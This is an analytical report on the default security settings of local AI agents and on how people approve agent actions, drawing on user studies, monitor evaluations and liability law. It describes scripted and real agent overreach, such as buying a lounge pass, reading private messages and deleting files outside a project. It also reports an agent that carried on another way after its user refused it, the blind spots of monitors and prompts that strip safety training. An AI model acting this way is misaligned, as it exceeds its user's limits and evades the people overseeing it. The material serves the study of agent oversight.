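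OpenClaw loosened its default permissions for running commands. According to its release notes from early April (OpenClaw, 2026), commands on the owner's computer or a linked device now default to "YOLO mode", short for "you only live once". The change appeared in a long list that also included fixes for chat formatting and image generation. An owner who updated without reading the list might not have noticed it.

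The earlier default is harder to establish. The January version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026) includes a sample policy that blocks commands, but this is weak evidence because the current version has nearly the same sample beside the opposite default. A notice in OSV, a database of software flaws, is better evidence. It states that a February version blocked commands by default, but it covers only Macs that the owner has linked to the agent. The April change shows that the defaults had not been fully permissive everywhere, but not that Joel would have seen a prompt for every command in January.

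The sandbox changed less. At the end of January, OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (2026) already described it as optional, with tools running directly on the computer when it was off. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, from September, states that the sandbox is off by default and that companies wanting a stricter setup must configure one. This leaves Joel, who has no security staff, with a looser setup than OpenClaw recommends for companies that do.

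A user's workaround can become a default, as happened with the address OpenClaw's gateway listens on inside a container. Early in 2026 the gateway listened on loopback, which made it unreachable through a published port. OpenClaw therefore told users in its documentation to make the gateway listen on every address or let the container share the computer's network. The developers later made listening on every address the default for containers, but they also required a login, so the change was less risky than it sounds.

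### Other tools that run agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, includes a sandbox that limits which files and networks the agent's shell commands can reach. Users open a panel with a short command and choose a mode. This is easier than building a container, but they have to know the panel exists. The sandbox doesn't cover everything that happens in a session, and it doesn't run natively on Windows, so Windows users have to install a Linux environment or use a container.

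Docker Sandboxes is a product for isolating agents, so users don't have to turn isolation on separately. Supported agents can share a store of "skills", which are reusable instructions for particular tasks. By default, a sandbox can read this store but not change it. This is a sensible middle setting because agents can use the skills, but a badly behaved one can't alter the instructions that others load. Users can let a particular sandbox change the store, or leave the store out.

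But people have to choose Docker Sandboxes, so its users are probably more cautious on average than OpenClaw's. If they had fewer accidents, it would be hard to tell how much of the difference came from the default.

### Keeping, loosening and removing

An open port could belong to someone who copied a container command, someone who wanted to use their model from a phone, or someone who meant to share it with strangers. These people need different kinds of help, and the evidence about them is uneven.

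**Some people keep an unsafe default.** The clearest evidence is that some don't update their software. LeakIX reported in 2026 that roughly 1,000 of its 12,269 servers, or 8%, ran versions of Ollama with a serious flaw first catalogued in 2024, so their owners had gone a long time without updating. The other 92% had either updated or installed Ollama more recently, but LeakIX's figures don't separate the two.

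Many OpenClaw owners probably also run the agent without prompts or a sandbox because they leave the defaults unchanged, but OpenClaw has published no figures on how many keep either default. Open Ollama containers are another case of users keeping a default, although none of the counts separates containers from ordinary installs.

**Others loosen a safe setting to get a function.** This is the most likely explanation for open Ollama servers outside containers, because the program accepted connections only from its own machine by default and somebody had to change that. LeakIX says the usual reason is wanting access from another machine. This is an informed guess, since LeakIX didn't ask the owners, but instructions from other companies support it. E2B, which hosts environments for AI agents, tells people who run OpenClaw there to make it listen on every address, because E2B's service can't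 connect otherwise. E2B's example includes a password, which limits the risk for customers who follow it.

Censys found open Ollama servers on unusual port numbers, some only slightly different from the standard one, and suspects that their owners were trying to hide them. A scanner that checks every port will still find them. If Censys is right, these owners recognized a danger but chose a protection that doesn't work well, like the wallet owner who split a seed phrase between two safes.

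**A smaller group removes safeguards on purpose.** SentinelLABS found standard "uncensored" system prompts, which instruct the model to ignore its safety training, on at least 201 hosts, or about one in 870. These prompts are good evidence of intent because nobody writes or copies one by accident, though the reason may be harmless, such as writing violent fiction.

The true number must be higher than 201. SentinelLABS could see only the prompts that servers revealed, and someone who downloads a model already retrained to refuse less doesn't need a special prompt. Scans also miss people who run such a model privately. We can therefore conclude from this count that deliberate removal happens among local AI users, but not whether it is rare.

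OpenClaw's April change made it even harder to tell from a configuration what its owner intended. Before the change, owners who let the agent run any command without asking had usually chosen to do so, at least on devices that blocked commands by default. Since then, an owner who made that choice can have the same configuration as one who has never heard of the setting.

The change could also provide some of the best evidence on whether local AI users stick with default settings. As Madrian and Shea did with pensions, OpenClaw could compare people who first installed the program in the months before and after April 2, and check how many had prompts turned on after 90 days. If most people in both groups kept the setting they were given, the default would be determining the outcome. If nearly everyone in the earlier group had turned the prompts off, the developers could fairly argue that the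 change only saved users some trouble. OpenClaw would need users' permission to collect their settings, and those who agreed might be unusually careful or unusually relaxed about privacy.

There is also little evidence on whether people notice their mistakes. SentinelLABS saw 36% of hosts only once, but an owner who noticed an open port and quickly closed it would look the same as one who switched off a laptop or whose home connection got a new address. If owners did notice quickly, that would count against the comparison with lost seed phrases, which owners usually discover too late. SentinelLABS found that machines on home and telecom networks held more models than average but were less often running one, which suggests that many of them come and go.

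## How well do people decide what an AI agent may do?

How much OpenClaw's cautious preset would protect Joel depends on how he answers its prompts. In a short simulation, people who answered a prompt for every action stopped about 60% of an agent's attempts to go beyond its task. In coding sessions, people stopped fewer than 14% of dangerous commands. Writing rules in advance didn't solve the problem, because most people's rules told the agent to ask them, and they usually said yes when it did.

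### A simulated day with an assistant

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on people like Joel. Overreach is an agent action that goes beyond the task the user gave. The 113 participants, all US adults who did not work in the software industry, each supervised an assistant through a scripted day in which it sorted their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans.

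The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were part of the job, such as replying to a dinner host or booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Participants saw a plain description of each action, including the amount, recipient or data involved, but were not told which actions were overreach.

Yan compared three designs. One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. In the second group, a model reviewed the actions first, approved eight and passed the other ten to the user. Before the day began, the third group set four standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and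 ran automatically.

| | Approve every action | Model review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people with standing rules let through an average of 4.2 of the seven overreach actions, compared with 2.8 for those who approved every action and 3.2 for those with model review. After adjusting for differences between actions, Yan estimated that people with standing rules let overreach through 20 percentage points more often than those who approved every action, with a plausible range of 8 to 32. The gap between standing rules and model review was about 15 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

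The first group still completed 94% of the required actions, so it did not do better simply by refusing more of everything. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts but saved little time over a single day because people first had to set them. The time saved could grow with longer use.

### Why the standing rules stopped so little

The 35 people with standing rules faced seven overreach actions each, or 245 in total. Their rules blocked 31 of these, let 15 run automatically and prompted the user about the other 199. Users approved 133 of those and refused 66. In total, 148 overreach actions went ahead, and users had approved about nine out of ten of them.

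So many actions led to prompts because 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", while only 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The categories were broad, which made a firm rule hard to choose. Deletion, for example, covered both a promotional email the user wanted gone and an old work timesheet the user had never mentioned. With "allow", the agent would have deleted the timesheet too, while "never" would have stopped it from deleting the email.

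Before the day began, Yan asked everyone about two example actions in each category. When people in the rules group answered the two examples differently, they usually chose "ask" for that category (53 of 66 cases). But many people also seem to have wanted to decide case by case. In another 52 cases, they answered "ask me first" to both examples, and in 51 of those they chose "ask" as the rule. Even for private information, where the user had requested neither example action, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Choosing "ask" was reasonable for someone who didn't know which actions would come up, but "never" would have blocked both of the private-information actions that followed without blocking anything useful.

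The people with "ask" rules were then more likely to approve every one of the seven overreach actions than people in the other groups.

| Overreach action | Approve every action | Model review | Own rules, if prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
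| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column is somewhat too high for a fair comparison, because people who had chosen "never" got no prompt and would probably have refused. But even if we count every action their rules blocked as a refusal and every action their rules allowed as an approval, the group let through 148 of 245 actions (60%), still far above the 40% in the group that answered every prompt.

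The experiment can't show why, but haste probably wasn't the reason, since people with standing rules spent about nine seconds on each prompt and people who approved every action spent about eight. People who have just set rules may feel that the rules have already dealt with anything serious, and treat the remaining prompts as a formality. Some also changed their minds. They approved 24 of the 56 prompts that involved a kind of overreach they had earlier said the assistant should never do on its own.

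Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control and reported similar levels of effort and understanding. Joel therefore couldn't judge whether his settings worked by how in control he felt, just as some wallet users wrongly felt safe from another collapse like FTX's.

Not every approval was a mistake, because Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, even if the user might have welcomed it. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, which seems sensible. Without that call, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, but the order of the groups stays the same. Someone might also want travel insurance, but it is harder to see why anyone would want an assistant to permanently delete a work timesheet. More than a third of the people who got a prompt about the deletion approved it.

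The study also has limits that matter for Joel. It had a single author and small groups. The money and messages were imaginary, so people may have been more careless than they would be with their own. But supervising the assistant was their only job, which should have made them more attentive than someone who is cooking dinner while an agent works.

After the first 100 submissions, Yan recruited people only for the standing-rules group, and 19 of its 35 members were therefore not assigned at random. Among the people who were, the gap between standing rules and approving everything was 25 points, so the late recruits did not create the result. But that comparison includes only 16 people with standing rules.

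In real use, standing rules would probably also let through some actions they should stop. In the experiment, a "never" rule always worked because Yan assigned each action to its category by hand. A real system has to work out each tool's category itself. When Yan built one that used a model to read the tools' descriptions, a "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it was meant to stop.

### If the reviewer had the last word

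The model that reviewed actions in Yan's experiment flagged all seven overreach actions and only three of the eleven required ones (moving a promotional email to the trash, booking the airport ride and deleting a duplicate itinerary). The 44 people in this group received a total of 308 prompts about overreach and approved 142, or 46%. All of the overreach that went ahead had been flagged by the model and then approved by a person.

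If the system had blocked everything the reviewer flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach but also the three required actions, so the assistant would have completed 8 of 11 tasks. With people making the final decision, it completed 96.9%, or about 10.7. For each user, blocking would have prevented about 3.2 more overreach actions and about 2.7 more useful ones.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the action. Leaving a promotional email in the inbox does almost no harm. A missing airport ride could make someone miss their flight, although they would probably notice and book it themselves if the assistant told them about the block. A public post announcing that the user is away from home is harder to take back. Outright blocking therefore looks better for actions that are hard to undo and that the user can easily do later.

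The reviewer's perfect score is unlikely to hold up elsewhere, because it reflects one set of answers about seven scripted actions. Claude Code has a similar reviewer, called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history.

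In a larger test, people stopped far fewer dangerous commands than a later version of the reviewer did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

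Auto mode blocked 937 commands, 800 of which a tester had approved. Testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so asking a person to check everything it let through would have raised the number blocked only to 943. Letting the person overrule auto mode, as Yan's design did, would have cut the number to 137 if the testers had answered the same way. They would probably have been more careful with a rare warning than with one prompt among dozens. The people in Yan's model-review group, who saw only ten prompts, did refuse just over half of the overreach.

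Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a destroyed file would not have hurt them. People may be more careful on their own machines. Anthropic also offers weaker evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

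A reviewer's score also depends on what it is supposed to catch. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) replayed 50 real agent sessions and looked for actions that went beyond what the user had already approved. For example, one agent working in one project folder deleted a folder in another. Auto mode caught only 6 of 291 such cases, because it mainly judged whether an action was dangerous in itself. Many of the 291 may have been harmless, so the 285 it missed were not necessarily all accidents. But checking only for obvious danger is not enough to keep an agent within the limits Joel has set.

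### Narrower permissions

If people choose "ask" because the categories are too broad, narrower ones should help them decide in advance. Li and colleagues tested this with ConLeash, a program that controls an agent's access to its tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a project update to two people at Acme. An ordinary prompt offers "allow once" or "always allow", and "always allow" covers every later email, including one that sends confidential revenue figures to an outside contractor. ConLeash lets the user limit the permission to certain recipients and attachments, and prompts the user again if the agent later tries to email the contractor.

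Sixteen people, most of whom used AI agents at least weekly, tried both kinds of prompt. They chose "always allow" for 46.3% of decisions when they could limit the permission, but for only 13.3% when it covered the whole tool. ConLeash could then let 41.9% of the agent's tool calls through without asking, and 15 of the 16 people preferred it.

ConLeash also let people write absolute rules in ordinary language, such as never sending a tax form to anyone. It enforced 45 of the 48 rules, failing on vague ones like "don't touch my photos". This is encouraging because Yan's participants rarely chose "never", but Li and colleagues had instructed people to write these rules. They were also testing their own program, on a very small sample. Asking users again helps only if they refuse the bad request, and the measures of preference and permission choices don't establish how often they would.

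A larger study of data sharing also suggests that people can commit to specific permissions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant. Participants decided whether it could share specific information with specific tools, such as a passport number with a travel booking service. On average they chose "always share" 33.8% of the time and "never share" 10.7% of the time. They settled about 45% of decisions in advance, compared with 19% of the rules in Yan's experiment. The tasks differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to narrower questions.

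People often chose poorly even when they decided in advance. Wu and colleagues sometimes had the assistant request information it didn't need, and warned participants that this might happen. When participants wrongly believed the assistant needed the information, they shared it about 78% of the time. When they correctly judged it unnecessary, they still shared it more than a third of the time. They also made the opposite mistake, withholding a Social Security number 46% of the time when the task required one. Fewer than one in five participants made appropriate choices for at least 90% of the data.

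Refusals can be too narrow as well. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One had refused several requests from a coding agent, which eventually stopped asking and carried on with the task in another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had tried to set. A user who refuses a command may mean "don't use that command" or "don't do this at all", and a prompt with only two buttons doesn't let them specify which.

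### Fatigue or justified trust?

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account of auto mode. One explanation is approval fatigue, in which people answer repeated prompts less carefully over time. Another is that most requests are fine.

We can't tell from the approval rate which is right. If only one request in 100 deserves a refusal, someone who judges every request correctly will approve 99%. Anthropic's test with planted commands is a better measure of care because it shows how people respond to bad requests. A user whose trust was well placed would approve routine requests quickly but still stop at a clearly dangerous one, which most of the testers did not do.

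The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue within the session can account for this drop, but not for the low starting rate. Some testers may have brought habits from earlier work with similar tools, and others may not have understood the command or cared what happened to a test environment.

Yan's experiment also suggests that fatigue only partly explains why people approve overreach. They may also find it easy to agree to an action that sounds helpful. Nobody answered more than 18 prompts, and the prompts used plain language, whereas many wallet requests show raw code. People still approved 40% of overreach when they answered every prompt, and the group with standing rules approved more despite seeing fewer prompts.

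Practitioners describe both explanations. After their interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after seeing many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of having an agent.

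But many also pay more attention when the risk is higher. In the same survey, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 82% said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. Someone whose agent works on a copy of the files can reasonably approve more requests without reading them. Salerno and colleagues recruited these volunteers partly through their own contacts and online communities. The answers are also self-reports, and people often overestimate how careful they are.

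Li and colleagues' 16 participants seemed less careful. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to make prompts go away. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

The best evidence that users' trust in agents is justified comes from how experienced users behave. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that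 new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, particularly for programmers, who can test the result and often restore an earlier version. But the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that people are watching for danger. Interrupting is the main way to object when users can't refuse an action at a prompt, so some of the increase may be refusals in another form. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder also played down the increase, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

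At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so some of the growth in automatic approval could also come from people who changed the setting because the requests annoyed them. The large number who changed it doesn't show that they had learned when the agent was safe.

Claude Code users seem to pay more attention when they are approving a whole plan than a single action. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people who click through individual commands will still read a description of the whole job. Joel might notice that a plan to tidy his downloads folder includes deleting old PDFs, but miss the same deletion when it is the thirtieth command in a row he is asked to approve. The gap doesn't measure safety judgement, though, because rejecting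 a plan often means asking for a better one.

Frequent approval is therefore mostly reasonable for ordinary requests, but it is poor protection against the rare bad one. Fatigue makes that protection worse, and trust built on hundreds of harmless requests may too. A mistaken approval would do less harm to a programmer with backups than to Joel, who has only one copy of his tax documents.

### Learning from past approvals

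If people answer prompts badly, software could try to answer for them. Wu and colleagues built a model that predicts whether a user would share a piece of data from that user's earlier choices and those of similar people. It matched people's firm choices 85.1% of the time. Its most confident predictions were 94.4% accurate but covered only 26% of requests, leaving the user to answer the rest.

The model did much worse with new users, with an accuracy of 66.9% when it had no record of their earlier choices. Always sharing would have been right 69% of the time, because people chose to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data. Accuracy rose to 77.7% after a user had answered between one and four queries. But even with the full history, the model would have shared about 15% of the data that people wanted to withhold.

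A correct prediction here also means only that the model gave the same answer as the user. The people who supplied the data often shared more than the task required, so a model that copied them perfectly would do the same. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. If Joel approves 50 commands because he wants to finish and go to bed, a system that learns from his answers could approve the next dangerous command without asking him.

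## Who bears the cost when safety is left to the user?

Joel may be right to approve the command and go to bed. Reading every prompt takes time each day and on most days prevents nothing. Security researchers have argued for decades that people who ignore security advice are often making a reasonable choice. But that argument is strongest when the person who saves the effort also bears the risk. If Joel's agent harms someone else, that person bears the loss for a check Joel skipped to save himself time. As of December 2026, neither EU nor US law clearly makes the developer of a free, open-source agent pay for such harm.

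### Passwords at two companies

In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) studied how people handle passwords at work. They collected 139 questionnaires, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction company. Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank, so the true share could be higher.

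The password rules themselves led many people to break them. One employee said he wrote his password down because he had to change it every month. Both companies had stopped generating passwords for their staff and told them to invent their own, but rarely explained what makes a password hard to crack. One man thought his wife's maiden name would be safe because a stranger was unlikely to guess it, not knowing that cracking programs try names first.

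This is an early example of burden shifting, moving the work or cost of security from a product's maker to its user. The security departments saw the bad passwords as proof that users were careless and brought in stricter rules. Those rules took more effort to follow, so people found more ways around them. An agent's developer could start the same cycle by responding to careless approvals with more prompts.

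Adams and Sasse thought most users would follow security rules if they understood the reasons for them. At the construction company, where the threats were obvious, people took good care of their own passwords. The study is small and didn't measure break-ins, so it is better evidence of why people break security rules than of how much harm results.

### Herley's arithmetic

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research doubted that users need more education. His paper *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) argues that most security advice isn't worth the effort, because it burdens everyone every day and benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

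To assess the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing, Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fall victim to phishing each year, and supposed that each victim spends 10 hours dealing with the consequences. On these figures, the average user loses 0.0037 × 10 × 60 = 2.22 minutes a year to phishing. Checking addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year. Even if the checks stopped every attack, they would take about 164 times as much time as they saved (365 ÷ 2.22).

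Herley valued the time of 180 million American adults at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage. At that rate, the checks against phishing would cost $15.9 billion a year and save $96 million in cleanup. Even counting the roughly $60 million a year that phishers stole, the checks would cost about 100 times as much as the harm, and banks refunded most of the stolen money.

Herley's general rule is that a precaution is worth taking only if it costs less than Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in the chance of harm and H is the size of the harm. For Marta, H is her whole balance because nobody will refund her. Suppose, using invented figures, that testing her backup takes an hour and cuts her chance of permanently losing the coins from 10% to 5%. The test is worth $50 to her if she has $1,000, but only $4 if she has $80. At the wage Herley uses, $4 pays for about 17 minutes, so an owner with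 $80 could sensibly skip the test.

Joel's prompts do worse. If he answers 50 a day for 250 days a year and takes eight seconds on each, roughly as long as Yan's participants did, he loses almost 28 hours a year, worth about $400. If he refuses 13.6% of dangerous commands, like the testers in Anthropic's coding study, the prompts break even only if dangerous commands would cost him about $3,000 a year without them (400 ÷ 0.136). Nobody has measured the real figure, but $3,000 seems high for an agent that tidies folders.

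Herley goes further and suggests that users understand the risks better than experts do, because they have seen how rarely ignoring a warning hurts them. That is plausible for phishing, which is common enough for people to hear about from friends, but less so for a bad backup, which its owner may not discover until the phone breaks. Many of the wallet users in the earlier studies didn't know who held their keys, and they can't have weighed a risk they had never heard of. Averages also don't show how the harm is spread. Someone might give up a few minutes a month to avoid a small chance of losing their savings, even if that time is worth slightly more than the expected loss, just as people buy insurance.

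### When the person who could prevent the harm doesn't pay for it

Herley compared the effort users make with the harm that they and their banks suffer. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, looked at what happens when one party can prevent the harm but another suffers it.

The best example in Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* is cash-machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson argues that this made banks in those three countries careless, and they eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security. The countries may have differed in other ways, but Anderson's explanation is convincing because the banks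 ran the machines and customers could do little to make them safer.

Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian's point that a computer owner might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own machine, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop someone from using it to attack Amazon. Joel similarly has good reason to protect his tax documents, but little selfish reason to stop his agent from sending a harmful link to everyone he knows.

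Software makers have a similar problem. Anderson argues that being first in a new market is so valuable that companies profit from shipping early and fixing security later. He argues that they also try to please the developers who build on their product, even if that leaves ordinary users to administer it. This could help explain loose defaults in AI agents, including the one that OpenClaw calls intentional. An agent that is useful on the first evening attracts users, while the harm from its settings comes later and falls mostly on people other than its maker.

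Moore and Anderson (2011) conclude that technology alone can't solve this problem, and that the law has to place liability on those who can fix it.

Governments shift the burden too. *Is the Responsibilization of the Cyber Security Risk Reasonable and Judicious?* (Renaud, Flowerday et al., 2018) describes how states advise citizens to protect their own devices and then leave them with the consequences. For fire safety, the state tells people to be careful, but it also regulates buildings and sends fire engines. Someone with a hacked laptop gets only advice, which often conflicts with other advice. *Cyber Security Responsibilization* (Renaud, Orgeron et al.) points out that organisations can hire trained staff, which individual citizens can seldom do.

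Renaud, Flowerday and colleagues ask whether device owners can be expected to have the necessary skill, and whether a few owners' failures will harm many other people. Local AI raises both concerns. Joel had to understand network addresses to keep strangers away from his model, and a stranger who takes over his agent can reach everyone in his contacts. Renaud and colleagues also suggest that free-market policies have helped cybercrime to grow. That argument is weaker, because the number of devices worth attacking grew over the same years, but the case for more active governments doesn't depend on it.

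### One stolen credential, three outcomes

Suppose a thief steals a credential and uses it to take $2,000.

If a thief uses Marta's debit card, her bank bears most of the loss. In the US, Regulation E limits her share to $50 if she reports the theft within two days of discovering it. Herley notes that this limit applies even if she wrote her PIN on the card. Her share can rise to $500 if she waits longer, and if she ignores her bank statement for more than 60 days, there may be no limit on her share of later thefts. Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive, she would normally pay at most €50, but she could lose the whole amount if she was grossly negligent.

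If it is her seed phrase, she loses $2,000. It makes no difference whether she was careless or the thief was very clever.

Now suppose the thief steals the password to Joel's agent. The agent messages his aunt in his name, asking to borrow $2,000, and she sends it. She never installed the agent, saw its settings or agreed to its terms. Her bank may refuse to refund her because the limits on liability for unauthorised card payments generally don't cover payments that customers make themselves.

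| | Marta's debit card | Marta's wallet | Joel's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses the money at first | Marta | Marta | His aunt |
| Who ends up paying | Mostly the bank, if Marta reports it quickly | Marta | His aunt, unless she wins a claim |
| Does the victim's carelessness matter? | Not to the US limit; gross negligence does in the EU | No, she pays either way | She had no control over the settings |
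| Who could have prevented it | The bank and Marta | Marta, with some help from the wallet's maker | Joel and the agent's maker |

The aunt could sue Joel, but she would generally have to show that his carelessness caused her loss. If he had kept the default settings, he could reply that he used the program as its maker supplied it. She could sue the maker instead, but open-source licences usually disclaim all liability. Although she never accepted the licence, she would still need a legal ground for her claim. Few people would pay a lawyer to pursue either claim over $2,000.

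The card rules work well because the bank that pays for a loss can also limit it. It can spot an odd payment, block the card, sometimes recover the money, and spread the remaining loss over millions of customers. The maker of a self-custody wallet can do almost none of this. If the law made it refund stolen coins, it would probably insist on holding the keys, and Marta would risk losing her coins in a collapse like FTX's.

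An agent's maker falls somewhere between the two, because it can't watch Joel's laptop but does choose the default settings. Under Moore and Anderson's principle, the maker would therefore be responsible for a dangerous default, and Joel for a setting he loosened when he had a fair chance to understand the risk. Neither should be able to pass the loss to Joel's aunt.

### Laws that put the duty on makers

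In the 2023 guidance Secure by Design, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies abroad asked software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security. This includes shipping products that are secure by default, meaning protected before the user configures anything. CISA would like makers to replace hardening guides, which explain how to make a product safe, with "loosening guides", which start from a safe product and explain the risk of relaxing each setting. OpenClaw's "hardened baseline" is a hardening guide. The guidance is voluntary, as is the pledge that CISA invited companies to sign in 2024.

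Britain went further with a narrow rule that, since April 2024, has required makers of connected consumer products such as cameras and routers to give each device a unique password or let the owner set one. That stops an attacker from opening every camera of one model with the same factory password. The rule doesn't cover programs that people download, and it generally leaves out laptops. It also wouldn't have helped Joel with Ollama, because it bans shared passwords but doesn't require a product to have a password.

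The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader. It covers software as well as hardware and requires makers to ship products in a secure default configuration that users can restore. Makers must also protect against unauthorised access, limit what the product exposes to the network and, where suitable, turn on automatic security updates with an easy way to opt out. A container that accepts connections from anywhere without a login would be hard to reconcile with these duties.

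But only part of the Act applies so far. Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, makers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026 and must make their products secure by default from December 11, 2027.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person injured by a defective program can claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. If a third party, such as a hacker or a careless user, also contributed to the harm, that doesn't reduce what the maker owes.

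Even so, the directive wouldn't help Joel's aunt, because it covers injury, property damage and the loss or corruption of personal data, but not purely financial loss. She would have a better claim if a defect had let the agent delete her family photographs.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Does it reach free local AI tools? |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's Secure by Design | Voluntary guidance | Only if the maker chooses to follow it |
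| UK password rule | In force since April 2024 | No, it covers connected devices |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties apply; secure-by-default duty starts in December 2027 | Yes if supplied commercially, even at no charge |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products marketed after December 9, 2026 | Yes, except open-source software supplied non-commercially |

Both EU laws exempt open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business. Software isn't exempt just because it's free, since a company can give a program away to sell something else. Ollama's makers also sell access to models in the cloud, so a regulator could well treat their free program as commercial. A hobbyist who publishes an agent and earns nothing from it would be exempt. The Cyber Resilience Act classes non-profit foundations that support commercially useful projects as "open-source software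 stewards". They need a security policy and must cooperate with the authorities, but they don't have a manufacturer's full duties or face its fines.

OpenClaw's position would depend on who supplies it and how they make money. This matters a great deal to Joel, but he is unlikely to look it up before installing OpenClaw.

The secure-by-default duty covers only some of the settings a user has to manage. It concerns cybersecurity, so it fits open ports, logins and updates well. It has much less to do with whether a model refuses a harmful request, and regulators would have to decide how far it applies to an agent that deletes files because it misinterpreted the user's instructions.

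### American proposals

The United States has no equivalent federal law, but legislators have drafted several. The most relevant is the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft on the most advanced AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs argues that the AI industry shouldn't get to police itself, since no other industry does.

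The liability clause is meant for third parties like Joel's aunt, but it might not help her. The model did what someone with the right password asked, so a court might not call its action unintended. She would have a stronger case if a web page had tricked the model into writing to her. The clause also applies to the model's developer, although the agent's maker may have chosen the loose default. A model small enough to run on Joel's laptop may not be advanced enough for the Act to cover. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

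The AI LEAD Act would instead apply ordinary product liability law to AI systems. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the government or private parties could sue a developer for defective design or failure to warn, among other grounds. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has also floated a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue.

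The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) has written model bills for US states that address changes made to AI models after release. One treats the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer, except where a third party has substantially altered the model. The institute's summary of that bill adds the requirement that the alteration be unforeseeable. This difference could determine who pays for harm caused by an "uncensored" open-weight model. Everyone in the field knows that people retrain these models to refuse less, so a developer could hardly call such a change unforeseeable. For catastrophic harm, a companion bill would make frontier developers pay even if nobody could show negligence or a defect.

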